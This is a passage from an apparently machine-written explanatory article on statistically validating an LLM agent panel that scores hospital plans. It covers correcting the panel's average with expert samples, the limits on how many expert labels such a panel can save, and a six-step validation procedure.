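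The calculation only requires each case to count as an agreement or a disagreement, so a hospital could adapt it to soundness scores by counting any score within one point of the clinicians' as agreement. It could use the spread of the agents' first scores to measure confidence. Unlike escalation alone, this method accounts for shared errors, because the calibration set includes plans on which the agents agreed. If clinicians rejected 20% of the unanimous scores, the panel would almost certainly fail a 10% limit at every threshold, and the hospital would learn that it can't rely on the panel alone for any plan.

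### Correcting the panel's average

Sometimes the hospital needs an average rather than a verdict on each plan, for example to compare two departments or two programs that write plans. In that case, a small expert sample can correct a large set of panel scores. The corrected average is

(panel mean for all plans) + (mean of expert score minus panel score in the sample).

Suppose the panel scores 1,000 plans, with a mean of 3.60. Clinicians score a random 100 of them, with a mean of 3.10, while the panel's mean for the same 100 is 3.70. The panel's scores are 0.60 points too high on average in the sample, so the corrected mean for all 1,000 plans is 3.60 − 0.60, or 3.00. This is lower than the clinicians' 3.10 because the panel rated the sampled plans slightly higher, on average, than the full set.

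If the sample is random, its mean difference is on average the same as the mean difference for all 1,000 plans. The method therefore removes the panel's bias on average, whatever its cause. It does not correct individual scores, so a plan that the panel overrated by two points may still be overrated afterwards.

The correction can also add noise if the panel's scores are only loosely related to the experts'. To limit this, the hospital can give the panel's information a weight w:

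(expert mean in the sample) + w × (panel mean for all plans − panel mean in the sample).

With w = 1, this is the same as the first formula, and with w = 0, it ignores the panel. Let σ_y and σ_x be the standard deviations of the expert and panel scores, r their correlation and n the number of plans that experts scored. If the panel has scored a very large number of plans, the variance of the estimate is

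(σ_y² − 2wrσ_xσ_y + w²σ_x²) / n.

This is smallest when w = rσ_y/σ_x, which gives σ_y²(1 − r²)/n. The expert scores alone would give σ_y²/n, so n expert scores are now worth as much as

n / (1 − r²).

In *IdeaScientist*, the best model's scores had a correlation of r = 0.59 with the experts' average. Combining 100 expert scores with model scores for an unlimited number of plans would then give an estimate as precise as 100/(1 − 0.348), or about 153, expert scores alone. With 1,000 plans, the equivalent would be about 146 expert scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error would fall from 0.20 to 0.16 points. With w = 1 and equal spreads, the equivalent would be at most 122 expert scores, and the correction would make the estimate less precise than using the experts alone if r were below 0.5.

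Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same relationship to calculate how many expert scores a study needs. A study that would need 200 expert scores without a model needs at least 200(1 − r²) with one, however many outputs the model scores. That minimum is 130 at a correlation of 0.59 and 60 when r² is 0.70. In the second case, a study with 2,000 model scores would need 65 expert scores.

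Choosing the sample carefully can provide much of the same benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten bands by their automatic scores and sampled each band in proportion to its size. They then averaged the human scores, weighting each band by its size. In their main comparisons, adding the best fixed correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They recommend starting with banded sampling alone, since estimating w from a few labels can add noise. They also found that concentrating labels on outputs that seem uncertain can make the estimate worse when people disagree about outputs that the model scores confidently.

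Escalated plans need separate treatment because they are not a random sample. Suppose the panel is unanimous on 900 of 1,000 plans and scores them 3.70 on average, while clinicians score the 100 escalated plans 2.50 on average. If a random check of the unanimous plans shows that the panel's scores are 0.40 too high, the corrected mean for those plans is 3.30. The overall mean is then 0.9 × 3.30 + 0.1 × 2.50, or 3.22. Leaving out the escalated plans would make a department look better if the panel disagreed more often on the department's worst plans.

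### The limit on saved expert labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when outputs are simply right or wrong and experts score a random sample, no other unbiased method can beat the optimally weighted correction. They also show that the correction can at most double the effective number of expert labels when the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system's answers. Under these conditions, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the expert labels is at most 0.5, which limits the gain to a factor of 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

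Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge's verdicts are also right on 90. Even if the judge catches all ten wrong answers, it must also reject ten correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the true labels is 0.44, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts can estimate the system's accuracy about as precisely as 180 expert labels alone.

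In the experiments, the possible gain was often well below a factor of two. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit doesn't apply when judging is substantially easier than doing the work. Checking whether a discharge summary contains three listed facts may be such a case, because a model that couldn't choose the facts may still find them.

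This theorem does not cover soundness scores from 1 to 5, but the formula for the weighted correction still applies to them. The panel's correlation with the experts would have to exceed 0.71 before 100 expert scores combined with panel scores could give a more precise estimate than 200 expert scores alone. The correlation in *IdeaScientist* was well below that, at 0.59, so a panel that scores research proposals is unlikely to replace most of the expert work.

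The correction is necessary even when agreement is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a system's success rate by 15 percentage points. If it errs in opposite directions for two systems, it could rank them wrongly even when they are almost 30 points apart. The bias can differ between systems, so the hospital needs a separate expert sample for each program whose plans it wants to compare.

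### A procedure for validating a panel

A hospital that wants to use a panel for soundness and other criteria could test it as follows.

1. Several clinicians independently score a random sample of plans before they see any scores or arguments from the panel. The specialists who labelled DREAM's test pairs read model-written reasons for and against each label, which may have influenced them. With at least three clinicians per plan, the hospital can also calculate the matched human baseline.

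2. The hospital scores the same plans with its best single model and with the full panel without debate. All three methods should have the same rubric and the same chance to explain their scores, and the panel without debate should generate as many scores as the debate does. These baselines can expose a very poor design. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, improved a multi-agent judge from 20.7% to 36.9% accuracy by letting it decline half of its comparisons. The small model it was built from was right on 73.4% of all the comparisons when asked directly.

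3. The panel debates each plan several times from a fresh start, so that the hospital can see whether separate debates reach the same score. The hospital keeps the agents' first scores from every run and checks whether they identify the panel's errors better than the disagreements that remain after the debate.

4. The hospital sets its escalation rule on half of the plans and tests it on the other half. It reports how many plans the rule escalates, how many errors remain among the accepted scores, and how many of those errors were unanimous.

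5. The hospital reports every result separately for each criterion. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. A panel may be good enough to check whether a plan includes a control but not to judge how much a missing control matters. The criteria that the panel predicts poorly should get more of the clinicians' time.

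6. The hospital repeats the check whenever a model, prompt, rubric or debate rule changes, or when it starts to receive a different kind of plan. A provider may update a model without changing its name, so clinicians should also keep scoring a small random sample, including unanimous plans, for as long as the panel is in use.
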